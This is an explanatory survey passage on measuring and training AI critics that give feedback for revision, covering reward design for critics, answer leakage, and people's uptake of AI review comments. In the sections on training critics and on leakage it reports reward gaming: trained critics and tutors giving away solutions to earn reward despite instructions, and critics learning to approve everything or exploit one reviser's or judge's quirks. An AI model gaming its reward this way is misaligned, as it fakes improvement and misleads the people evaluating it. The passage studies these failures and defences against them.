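The simplest way to avoid new faults is to tell the reviser to leave sound material alone. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. Telling the model to preserve the existing code cut a measure of excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. But stricter limits may lower the pass rate. *PreciseCoder* reports that this tends to happen when a model is trained to make smaller edits, so its method rewards necessary edits instead of small ones.

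Limiting the size of edits makes the score depend less on faults the reviser introduces by accident. But it also favours critics who ask for local repairs, because the reviser can't reorganise the whole piece within the limit. And it does little to prevent faults like the double-escaped percent sign, which came from a small edit.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan before the research agent saw it. For OpenAI's agent, this cut the break rate from 29.6% to 16.1%. However, the agent was acting on GPT-4.1's instructions, so a vague critique could score well because GPT-4.1 had made it more precise. Coverage also did not reflect a loss of citation support. The share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 22.2 points after ordinary revision, 26.3 with the plan, and 30.4 with the separate reviser.

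**Rollback.** Ma, Huang and colleagues reran the tests after every turn. If the pass rate had dropped, they showed the model its last working version and gave it one more try. They compared this with a recap, which reminded the model of all the earlier requirements. These are the average pass rates at the first and last turns:

| Model | Remedy | First turn | Last turn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
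| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 87.6% | 75.8% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Recap | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rollback | 91.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 76.1% | 31.6% | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recap | 76.1% | 35.8% | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rollback | 76.1% | 47.3% | 28.8 |

The recap looks more useful for DeepSeek-V3 than it was, because the run with the recap happened to start higher. Its small effect fits the finding that conflicts were more common than forgetting. Rollback worked much better, but the tests that triggered the retry were also used for the final score. A trial of critics would need to keep some tests out of the retry check, to see whether the retry preserved the program or only the behaviour being checked. The reviser without a critique should get the same chance to retry.

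A system can also keep the draft whenever the revision scores lower. This rule is sensible in use, but it makes a negative revision gain impossible. Suppose a critic's advice raises half the drafts by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5. The true average gain is zero, but the measured gain under this rule is 2.5. Random variation in the scores would have the same effect, so even a useless critic would appear to help. A tester judging the critic should therefore score every revision before applying the rule.

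Zhang studied how to decide in advance whether revision is worthwhile, using 29 open models that revised their answers without a critique. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. But revision can still help a model that makes a large share of its right answers wrong, if it has few right answers to lose. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B made 44 of its right answers wrong (19.1%) but corrected 381 wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points.

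Zhang also trained predictors to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on signs in the first answer such as the model's confidence. On a reading task, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with the predictor. On a task about cause and effect, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the predictor it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every predictor was tested on fresh questions. If a tester used a predictor like this to choose which drafts a critic reviewed, the score would depend on those choices, and even an excellent critic could show no gain.

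## Training critics on the improvement they cause

A developer who can measure how much a draft improves after a critique can use that measurement to train the critic. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the outputs with high rewards more likely. Here the outputs are critiques, and the reward depends on the revisions that follow them.

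Developers who train a critic on the improvement it causes don't have to grade its critiques directly. But anything besides a critique's quality that can raise a revision's score becomes a more serious problem, because the critic can learn to exploit it during training.

The idea goes back to *RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023), which trained a small critic for GPT-3, a model more than 200 times the critic's size. The researchers could not retrain GPT-3, so they trained the critic to write criticism that GPT-3 could use. In one task, GPT-3 had to list the steps for an everyday activity. The plan for putting soap in a dishwasher left out opening the dispenser, and a human critic had noted that this must be done before adding the soap.

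The critic first learned to imitate critiques like this one. Then, for plans and summaries, it received a reward based on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a revision shares with a reference answer. On three tasks, revisions that used its critiques scored up to 10% higher, in relative terms, than revisions that used critiques from other automatic critics. ROUGE is fast but crude, since a good plan scores badly if its wording differs from the reference. The soap example also comes close to answer leakage, because the critique nearly states the missing step.

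### How CTRL turns tests into a reward

Programs allow a cleaner reward because a computer can test them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, call their method CTRL. Their critic and reviser both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, but only the critic changed during training. They used 18,820 programming problems that came with tests. For each problem, the procedure is:

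1. The reviser writes a draft.
2. The critic writes several critiques of that one draft.
3. The reviser rewrites the draft once for each critique.
4. A program tests every revision and gives the critique behind it a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise.
5. Training makes the critiques that beat the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

With x for the problem, y0 for the draft, c for the critique and y1 for the revision, the critic's objective is to maximise:

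J(θ) = E[ R(y1) ], where c ~ Qθ(x, y0) and y1 ~ π(x, y0, c)

Qθ is the critic, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The reviser π stays fixed, R is the reward, and E is the average over problems, drafts, critiques and revisions. The comparison in the last step uses a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

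Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the function that opens files in /safedir. The first recommends using both realpath and commonpath, and the revision passes all four tests. The second recommends only commonpath, so symlinks still get through. The third criticizes a variable name, and the fourth approves the draft. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The first critique therefore has an advantage of +1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. The second critique was half right but gets the same advantage as the useless ones, because a critique is rewarded only if the revision passes every test.

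All the critiques in a group concern the same draft, and the same reviser acts on them, so a hard problem or a weak reviser lowers every reward without favoring any critique. Subtracting the draft's score or the score of a direct revision from each reward would not change their ranking, since both scores are the same for the whole group. Apart from luck, then, ranking the critiques by their final scores is the same as ranking them by attributable gain.

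This only compares the critiques with each other, though, so if four critiques are all worse than no critique, the least bad one still has a positive advantage. If every revision passes or every revision fails, all the advantages are zero and the critic learns nothing from that draft.

Xie and colleagues first tried a more common kind of reinforcement learning, in which a second network predicts the reward. Its predictions were too noisy because a draft can receive many different critiques, and each can lead to many different revisions. Comparing critiques within a group removes the need for these predictions.

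Before any of this, the critic learned by imitation. The untrained model wrote example critiques after seeing how each draft did on its tests. Its instructions were to praise a passing draft briefly, suggest starting again if the draft failed completely, and use the error message if it failed in part. The critic then learned to write such critiques without seeing the test results.

### What the trained critic changed

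CodeContests is a set of hard competition problems. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser, these are the results in percent of all drafts:

| Critic | Correct at the end | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the drafts) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
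| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

Each final figure equals the drafts' 7.88% plus the repairs minus the breakages, to within 0.01 because of rounding. For the trained critic, 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76.

The trained critic beat the untrained one by 3.40 points, of which 2.43 came from extra repairs and 0.97 from fewer breakages. Imitation alone had increased both repairs and breakages, leaving the final score unchanged. Much of what the critic then learned from reinforcement learning was evidently to leave working programs alone. Critiques from GPT-4o, a stronger model, led to slightly more repairs than CTRL's but more than twice as many breakages.

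CodeContests has 165 test problems, so the rise from 7.88% to 11.76% is only about six more problems solved. The untrained model also reached 11.76% when it could see the draft's test results before criticising it. Training therefore helped about as much as showing the critic those results, and the trained critic doesn't need them.

The comparison does not include direct revision without a critique, so part of the 3.88-point gain may come from having a second attempt. A second attempt can't explain the 3.40-point lead over the untrained critic, because both critics had the same drafts and reviser. But the trained critic also prompted much larger rewrites. The average similarity between draft and revision was 0.31, compared with 0.48 for self-critique, on a scale where 1 means identical code. A critic that correctly recognised failed drafts and recommended starting again would earn some reward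 even if it never found a bug.

The advice also made programs more likely to run out of time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 16.6% of the revisions did, compared with 10.5% of first drafts and 8.9% of revisions after GPT-4o's critiques.

### A different, stronger reviser

Xie and colleagues then gave the same critic a new partner. GPT-4o wrote the drafts and revised them, with critiques from three sources. These are the percentages of correct programs after one revision (MBPP+ is a set of basic programming tasks):

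| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the drafts) | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 | 43.53 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 | 44.09 |
| GPT-4o | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 | 44.40 |
| CTRL | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 | 44.75 |

On CodeContests, the critic also helped GPT-4o, a reviser it had not been trained with. After five rounds, its lead over GPT-4o's own critiques had grown, with scores of 25.45% and 20.61%. Xie and colleagues see this as evidence that a weaker model can help supervise a stronger one.

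The LiveCodeBench results are evidence against a general claim. The trained critic was the least useful of the three on that benchmark, and its untrained version was the most useful. The order was reversed when Qwen2.5-Coder was the reviser. The differences are only a point or two, so they could be due to chance, but we'd also expect this pattern if some of the training had fitted the critic to Qwen2.5-Coder, the reviser it was trained with.

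### Rewarding the verdict as well

A critic that can't tell good drafts from bad ones will either miss faults or invent them. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewards based only on revisions do not fix this. They trained critics on school mathematics problems with three different rewards:

- 1 if the revision was right and 0 if it was wrong;
- the revision's score minus the draft's score;
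- 1 for repairing a wrong draft, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 whenever the revision was wrong.

With the first two, the critics became too conservative. They seldom made right answers wrong, but they did not get much better at correcting wrong ones. With the third, the critics became too aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but still making some right ones wrong. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

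The aggressive behaviour makes sense because repairing a wrong draft adds 1 to the reward, while spoiling a right one subtracts only 0.2. The conservative behaviour is harder to explain. Perhaps approving drafts was the easiest way to earn the reward, since about two thirds of them were right to begin with. CTRL's results fit the same complaint, since a combined score for judging right and wrong programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation, and then only to 69.1 during reinforcement learning.

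Xi and colleagues therefore split the training in two. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict on the draft and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the reviser does. In the second, it earns 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a further penalty for drifting far from the critic of the first stage. On the MATH problems, the results with two sizes of Qwen2.5 were:

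| Training of the critic | 3B, revisions right | 3B, verdicts right | 7B, revisions right | 7B, verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (first answers) | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL's reward | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The smaller reviser scored 45.9% without the second stage, so the revision reward added 2.7 points. Imitation and the verdict reward accounted for most of the rise from 36.9%.

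A second group reached a similar design from the other direction. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, began with a critic trained only by imitation. (This is Qiaoyu Tang, not the Zhengyang Tang of RealCritic.) It judged 80.6% of answers correctly on AIME25, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 51.8% for the untrained model. Yet acting on its critiques raised the reviser's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Its critiques often reached the right verdict by poor reasoning, or merely restated what the problem asked for. Their reward was:

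reward = verdict score + λ × revision score

The verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The revision score is the share of eight revisions that are correct, but it counts only if the draft was wrong and the critic recognised that it was. The weight on the revision score, λ, was 0 for the first 600 training steps, to save the compute needed to generate revisions, and 1 for the next 300.

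To see what the revision score contributed, Tang and colleagues trained another critic for longer with λ still at 0. With that critic, the reviser scored 19.6% on AIME25, 21.7% on AIME24 and 53.6% on a set of Olympiad problems, compared with 21.2%, 23.0% and 55.7% with a critic whose training included the revision score. These improvements of 1.3 to 2.1 points are modest, and again most of the progress came from rewarding correct verdicts. When a stronger reasoning model was both critic and reviser, including the revision score added 1.2 points on AIME25 and slightly lowered the other two results.

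Verdicts matter so much in *RefCritic* because the reviser changes a draft only if the critic calls it wrong. Once the critic approves a draft, the reviser can neither damage it if it is correct nor repair it if it is wrong.

A critic can also exploit the verdict reward when most drafts deserve the same verdict. If 90% of requirements are met, a critic that approves everything is right 90% of the time. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* prevents this for web pages by adding the critic's accuracy on failed requirements to its accuracy on satisfied ones and subtracting 1. A critic that approves everything then gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The critic trains on this score alone for 15 updates, then on a mix of it and the improvement in the page.

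### Letting a judge decide

For essays and conversations, the reward has to come from a judge. Yu and colleagues have the reviser write five revisions for each critique and ask a large model whether it prefers each revision or the draft, showing it each pair in both orders. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critique's "utility" is the average score. Training compares four critiques of the same draft and makes the critic more likely to write those with higher utility.

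The experiments covered dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 judging the final results. Revisions based on critiques from an untrained Llama-2-7B received an average preference score of 70.8 out of 100. Direct revision, without a critique, scored 72.6, so the untrained critic apparently didn't help. Training the critic on utility raised the score to 81.1, while training it on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves raised it only to 72.3.

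A judge may prefer the revision even if the critique didn't cause the improvement. Kim and colleagues designed their reward, TAIScore, to address this. A judge sees the task, draft, critique and revision. The judge first rates how valid the critique is, how much the reviser used it, how much the revision improved what the critique addressed, and whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward.

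To compare rewards, they trained one critic with TAIScore (the trained critic from their test of shuffled critiques), one with a judge's preference between draft and revision, and one with a judge's rating of the critique alone. Qwen3-8B then revised the same WritingBench drafts with each critic's advice. The last column again subtracts the 0.97 points from direct revision:

| Reward during training | Revision gain | Attributable gain |
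|---|---|---|
| Quality of the critique alone | +1.90 | +0.93 |
| Revision compared with draft | +2.11 | +1.14 |
| TAIScore | +2.78 | +1.81 |

The critic trained with TAIScore had an attributable gain almost 60% larger than that of the critic trained on outcomes. This is a little surprising, since group comparison already holds the draft and reviser constant. Noise is one plausible explanation, because the reviser wrote only one revision per critique. A judge who can see the critique may notice when an improvement has nothing to do with it.

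The advantage was smaller in the next stage, when Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each critic's revisions. The model scored 75.96 on WritingBench after training on the TAIScore critic's revisions and 75.63 after training on the outcome critic's, a small lead but larger than the usual variation between runs.

Rewarding a critic for the improvement it causes can also train it to fit the preferences of one particular judge. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored four critiques for each of 200 tasks that gpt-oss-120B had already scored. The two judges chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the tasks, so the scores probably don't reflect a quirk of one model, though the two models may share the same preferences.

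### Giving away the answer

The simplest way for a critic to earn a revision reward is to solve the problem and put the solution in the critique. CTRL's objective is highest when every revision is correct, whether the reviser understood the fault or copied a program from the critique. TAIScore might not detect this either. If the critic writes a missing paragraph and the reviser pastes it in, the criticism is valid, the reviser has fully adopted it, and the draft has improved as the critic intended.

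Measured leakage rates for trained critics are hard to find, but researchers have measured the same problem in AI tutors. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to tutor a student simulated by another language model. The reward was the share of the student's later attempts that were right. The student attempted the same problem and could still see the tutor's words, much as a reviser can see the critique. The reward fell by a penalty λ if judges decided that the tutor had given away the solution or otherwise taught badly.

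| Tutor | Rise in student's success | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the leakage, even though the tutor had instructions not to reveal solutions. Judged only by the student's success, this tutor was the best of the five. With the strongest penalty, the student improved much less, which suggests that a good part of the 36.2 points came from copying. The student still improved almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor, and the leakage was far lower, so the tutor had learned something from the reward besides giving away answers.

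A critic may leak less than these tutors, since it writes one critique instead of holding a long conversation, but the incentive is the same. The CTRL critic's prompt forbids direct solutions, but so did the tutor's, so instructions also look like a weak safeguard.

### Defences against leakage

A tester can hide the answer before the reviser reads the critique, as the program in *Feedback Friction* did by replacing it with "[masked]". This works best when the answer is a single number, and an essay has no agreed answer to hide. Masking also wouldn't stop a critic from writing out all but the last step. Some of the tutors did something similar by asking questions such as "2+3=?", whose answers were pieces of the solution.

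In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to make it useless for the tutor to give away the solution. After the tutoring, a program hid everything the tutor had said, leaving only what the student had written, and the student then had to solve a new problem of the same kind.

A 4B tutor trained in this way still gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues. The figure fell to 31% when a separate judge also checked each dialogue, with a fixed penalty for giving away the solution or making a factual error. The student learned nearly the same amount in both cases, 0.23 and 0.25 of the possible improvement. Macina and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't unlearn a habit that isn't penalised. The comparison rests on one training run of one model size, but it suggests that removing the incentive to give away the solution isn't enough, and developers have to penalise it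 directly.

The new-problem test also suits tutors better than critics, because a tutor is supposed to leave the student able to manage alone. A critic is supposed to improve the draft at hand, and a reviser can hardly act on a critique they can't see.

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, offer a cheaper check, though their model rewrites questions instead of criticising answers. It earns a reward when another model, the solver, gets the rewritten question right, so it too could cheat by slipping in the answer. To detect this, they measure perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict:

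ratio = perplexity of the right answer given the original question ÷ perplexity of the right answer given the rewritten question

If the ratio is above a threshold, the rewrite has made the answer suspiciously easy to predict and loses some of its reward. A developer could apply the same test to a draft with and without its critique. The threshold would be hard to set, because an honest critique should also make the right answer easier to predict. For example, a critic that says a meeting lasts 60 minutes instead of the required 75 has described the fault accurately and also supplied the correction.

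Other defences filter out critiques that give away the solution. RealCritic's check for critics that supply their own solution could also be used in training. Tang and colleagues first trained their critic to imitate example critiques, after removing those that risked leaking solutions. But the reward in their later reinforcement learning did not penalise leakage, and the output of one of their critics grew from about 500 tokens (pieces of words) to 3,500 during that stage. A critic that reasons at such length may well solve the problem along the way, and could then include the solution in its critique.

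### One reviser's habits, and luck

A critic that trains with a single reviser can also learn what works only on that reviser. It might learn that a certain phrase makes the reviser start again, or that the reviser ignores everything after the first point. Some of this is useful if the two will always work together, and Kim and colleagues deliberately match critics to revisers, but it is a drawback if the critiques are meant to help revisers in general.

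Zhou and colleagues reduce the risk by training with three solvers of different sizes. If every rewrite of a question fails, the next attempt at that question goes to a stronger solver, and if every rewrite succeeds, it goes to a weaker one. This also avoids groups with identical rewards, from which a model learns nothing. The rewritten questions helped models that weren't used in training. For example, Llama-3.1-70B's average on seven sets of problems rose from 54.1% to 57.4%, although training had used only small Qwen models. The rewriter had therefore learned something general, but this result alone does not prove that the variety of solvers was the reason.

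Luck affects every reward that depends on a single revision. Suppose four critiques are all useless and each revision has a 30% chance of passing anyway. There is about a 75% chance (1 − 0.3⁴ − 0.7⁴) that some revisions pass and others fail, in which case the critic would learn to prefer some useless critiques to others. These errors should mostly cancel out over many drafts, so luck slows training more than it misdirects it.

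Averaging over several revisions per critique makes the reward steadier. Yu and colleagues use five revisions, and Tang and colleagues use eight. With eight, the standard deviation in this example falls from 0.46 to 0.16. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* also averages over revisions and subtracts the draft's score. Averaging requires the reviser to write many more revisions.

*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in text with images. To discourage generic advice, it gives zero reward to feedback that leads to no verifiable correction, and calls such feedback neutral. But when rewards are compared with the group average, zero is neutral only if the other critiques also received zero. If one of them led to a correction, the critiques with zero reward fall below the average and the critic becomes less likely to produce them, including any accurate critique whose revision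 happened to fail.

Luck matters more when a developer uses revisions to choose training examples, because a lucky critique then stays in the data. Jin and colleagues, who use weak critics to train strong models, keep a critique only if the revision is correct and a separate rubric check finds the critique relevant and useful as guidance. The rubric check should remove vague or irrelevant critiques that happened to precede a correct revision, but it again requires judging a critique by its text.

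## People revising their work after AI feedback

To test how much a critique helps people revise, testers divide them into groups at random, give the groups different feedback, and compare the average scores of their revisions. A model can revise the same draft once with a critique and once without, but a person can't forget a critique and start again. If the groups are large, skill and motivation should be about equal in each, so the difference in average scores estimates the attributable gain.

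A control group matters as much with people as with models, because people also improve their work without help, as the crowdworkers in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* did.

People can also skip the feedback, and acting on it costs them time, so a busy person may sensibly leave a small fault alone. When some people skip the feedback and it has no effect on them:

average effect = share who use the feedback × average effect on those who use it

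If feedback adds 10 points to the work of those who use it, but only a fifth of people do, the average effect is 2 points. Comparing only the users with the control group would lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who act on feedback are probably more conscientious than those who don't.

People also learn, so feedback on one piece of work may improve the next. That leaves four outcomes to measure:

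- whether people revise at all;
- which comments they act on;
- whether the work gets better;
- whether they do better next time, without the feedback.

### Whether people revise at all

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, sent scientists AI feedback they hadn't asked for. They took 31,020 papers that were posted in the first half of 2024 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before journals publish them, and were still in their first version. For a random half of the papers, they emailed the authors a private link to an AI review, with suggested titles and a grammar check. They didn't contact the other authors.

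Over the next month, authors in the feedback group posted about 4.4 revised versions per 100 papers, compared with 3.9 in the control group. This is a relative increase of about 12.6%, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect on authors who read the feedback may have been larger. If a tenth of the group opened the link and the email had no effect on the rest, those who opened it would have posted about 5 extra revisions per 100 papers.

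These figures are very weak evidence about quality, because Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the new versions were better. A new version might only correct one typo, or it might introduce a mistake. The one-month limit also favours criticism that is easy to act on. An author who learns that a paper needs another experiment may take half a year to respond, and would count as not having revised.

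The email may also have worked as a reminder to make changes the authors already had in mind. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email with no feedback, but thought authors might dismiss it as spam. They give two reasons for thinking the feedback itself mattered. First, a program's comparison of the versions showed that the feedback group had made somewhat more substantive changes, on matters such as ethics and novelty, but hardly any more surface edits. This is relevant but comes from an exploratory analysis. Second, the feedback group used AI more in later papers. This is weaker evidence, because an email that demonstrates an AI tool could lead people to try such tools even if they ignored the feedback.

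The increase was statistically significant among early-career authors, authors with fewer widely cited papers, and teams outside English-speaking countries. It was not significant among their more established or English-speaking counterparts. This fits the idea that feedback helps most where it is scarce, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another does not show that the groups differ.

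*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger response to AI feedback at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. In this trial, reviewers could revise their own peer reviews of submitted papers. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and used another 22,364 as controls. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, an AI system posted private comments that pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

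The system commented on 18,946 of the selected reviews. Most of the others needed no feedback, and the rest got none because the system's comments failed automatic quality checks. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the controls. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first figure leaves out reviews that were already good. But even if none of the reviewers it leaves out changed anything, 22.4% of the selected group updated their reviews, so the feedback raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

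Effort and timing probably explain much of the difference from the arXiv trial. The ICLR reviewers had finished writing their reviews an hour earlier, and they typically got three or four comments they could address in a few sentences. The arXiv authors got feedback on a whole paper one to five months after posting it. A critic could therefore look much better or worse depending on when its feedback arrives and how much work it creates.

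### Which suggestions people act on

The ICLR system made 69,836 suggestions, and reviewers adopted 17.7% of them, according to an AI model that compared the versions of each review. The suggestions they didn't adopt were not necessarily bad, since most reviewers changed nothing at all. Those who did update their reviews adopted an average of 69% of the suggestions they got. The adoption rate was similar for different kinds of suggestion, between 14% and 18%, so whether a reviewer came back to the review seems to have mattered more than what the suggestion was about.

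Adopting a suggestion can mean different things. One reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on classifying images. The system offered two sample questions about how the method might extend to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The reviewer may have wanted to know this from the start, or may have replaced a demand the paper had already met with a new one.

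People can also adopt suggestions that they should reject. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, a study from September 2026, tested this in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, of which four were sound and four had deliberate flaws:

- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references;
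- an irrelevant source of data;
- an illogical interpretation of possible results;
- a structure that was wrong for a proposal.

The students decided which suggestions to accept, and the model rewrote the proposal accordingly. So the student controlled the uptake, but the model did the revising. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The first, second and last rows below are the study's results, and the other two follow from them:

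| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| All suggestions accepted | 73% | 63.5% |
| Correct decisions | 58% | 72.5% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

A student who accepted every suggestion would have made 50% correct decisions, and the first group did only a little better than that. Having to write reasons helped considerably. Students who did so accepted each of the four flawed suggestions less often, with no significant change in how often they accepted the sound ones.

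The third row shows a problem with judging a writing assistant by the share of its suggestions that people accept. The written reasons lowered the overall acceptance rate by almost ten points while the students' decisions got better, so the improvement would have looked like a failure by that measure.

Simply making students decide on each suggestion separately did not seem to help. In a third group, which could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32% did, almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight one by one. All the students had seen a note warning that AI can make mistakes.

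It is less clear why the written reasons worked. Writing them took time, and asking for them may have hinted that something was wrong with the suggestions. Tao and colleagues note that general suspicion should also have reduced acceptance of sound suggestions, but that acceptance did not fall. Still, the reasons were often thin, such as "worth adding" or "not really necessary". Some students also made the right decision for the wrong reason. Of those who rejected the made-up theory, 24 said it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true.

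We can't use the acceptance rates to estimate how often students accept bad advice in ordinary use, because half the suggestions were flawed on purpose. The activity was also ungraded, and nobody scored the revised proposals, so the trial shows that students chose better suggestions but not whether their proposals were better as a result.

### Counting the comments that programmers accept

Software companies often report how many of an AI reviewer's comments programmers act on, as OpenAI does for its own reviewer. These figures are easy to collect because programmers discuss and record every change on platforms such as GitHub. But two large studies from July 2026 suggest that the figures are a poor measure of how useful the comments are.

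Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects. They used GPT-5.1 to classify programmers' replies to 31,073 of CodeRabbit's comments, after checking that the model mostly agreed with human annotators. Programmers accepted 36.4% of the comments, by changing the code or opening a ticket to deal with the problem later. They discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

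But 42% of the rejected comments were valid, and the programmer turned them down because the choice was deliberate or because they just preferred the existing code. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended adding code to handle errors, and the programmer replied that the project was still a prototype and didn't need any yet. Adding these comments to the accepted ones raises the share from 36% to 60%. A valid comment that nobody wants isn't very helpful, though. The 60% measures how often the critic was right, and the 36% measures how often its advice suited the programmer's plans.

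An even bigger problem is that programmers usually did not reply, so the study covers only about 9% of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit made in these projects. A silent programmer may have fixed the fault or ignored it, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3% to 94%.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, used a measure that doesn't depend on replies. On GitHub, people can mark a discussion as resolved. The researchers counted how often they did so for 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers, and had a language model sort the comments by subject. The last column below combines their figures to show how many of each tool's comments both concerned a functional defect, meaning that something was missing or did not work properly, and ended up resolved:

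| AI reviewer | Comments | Resolved | Resolved and about a functional defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 13.2% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 59.1% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 48.5% |

Copilot has the highest resolution rate and Codex the lowest. But many of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code, while almost 90% of the other two tools' resolved comments were about functional defects. Someone who cares mainly about defects would rank Copilot last. The three tools also reviewed different code, so neither ranking is a fair comparison.

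The resolution rate also misses some successes. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved, and in 114 of them the programmer had accepted the comment. In others, the programmer had put the change off, asked someone else to do it, or decided that the fault was an acceptable compromise. (The 470 discussions all had replies, which most unresolved comments did not, so the share of hidden successes may be different elsewhere.)

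Presentation affects acceptance too. In that study, the best predictor of whether programmers acted on a comment was whether it came with replacement code they could apply directly. They acted on long comments less often. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in more than 22,000 comments from earlier tools. Programmers were more likely to change the code if a comment was short, included code, or came from a tool they had chosen to run on that change. Clear, usable advice is a merit in a critic, but programmers will also tend to act on a one-line patch for a trivial fault more often than on a careful account of a serious design problem, which may take days to fix.

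Even when a programmer accepts a comment and changes the code, the fault may survive. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example in which a function should reject every quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four changes:

| Version | What changed | Rejects −3 | Rejects 0 |
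|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | no | no |
| 1 | Someone reformats the code | no | no |
| 2 | A new check rejects negative numbers | yes | no |
| 3 | A separate function does the check properly | yes | yes |
| 4 | Someone edits that function | yes | no |

If a tester counts a comment as successful once the lines it refers to have changed, version 1 counts as a success. If the tester checks only the reviewer's example, −3, versions 2 and 4 also pass, although only version 3 is right.

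Alenezi measured these errors in artificial code histories containing 441 such faults. Treating a comment as resolved once its lines had changed was wrong in 72.9% of cases where the fault remained. We can't apply that figure to real projects, because Alenezi wrote the histories to include partial repairs and faults that came back. Alenezi proposes attaching tests to each comment and rerunning them whenever someone changes code that they depend on. With three tests per fault, this method wrongly marked remaining faults as resolved 11% of the time and caught about 80% of the faults that returned.

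### Whether the work gets better

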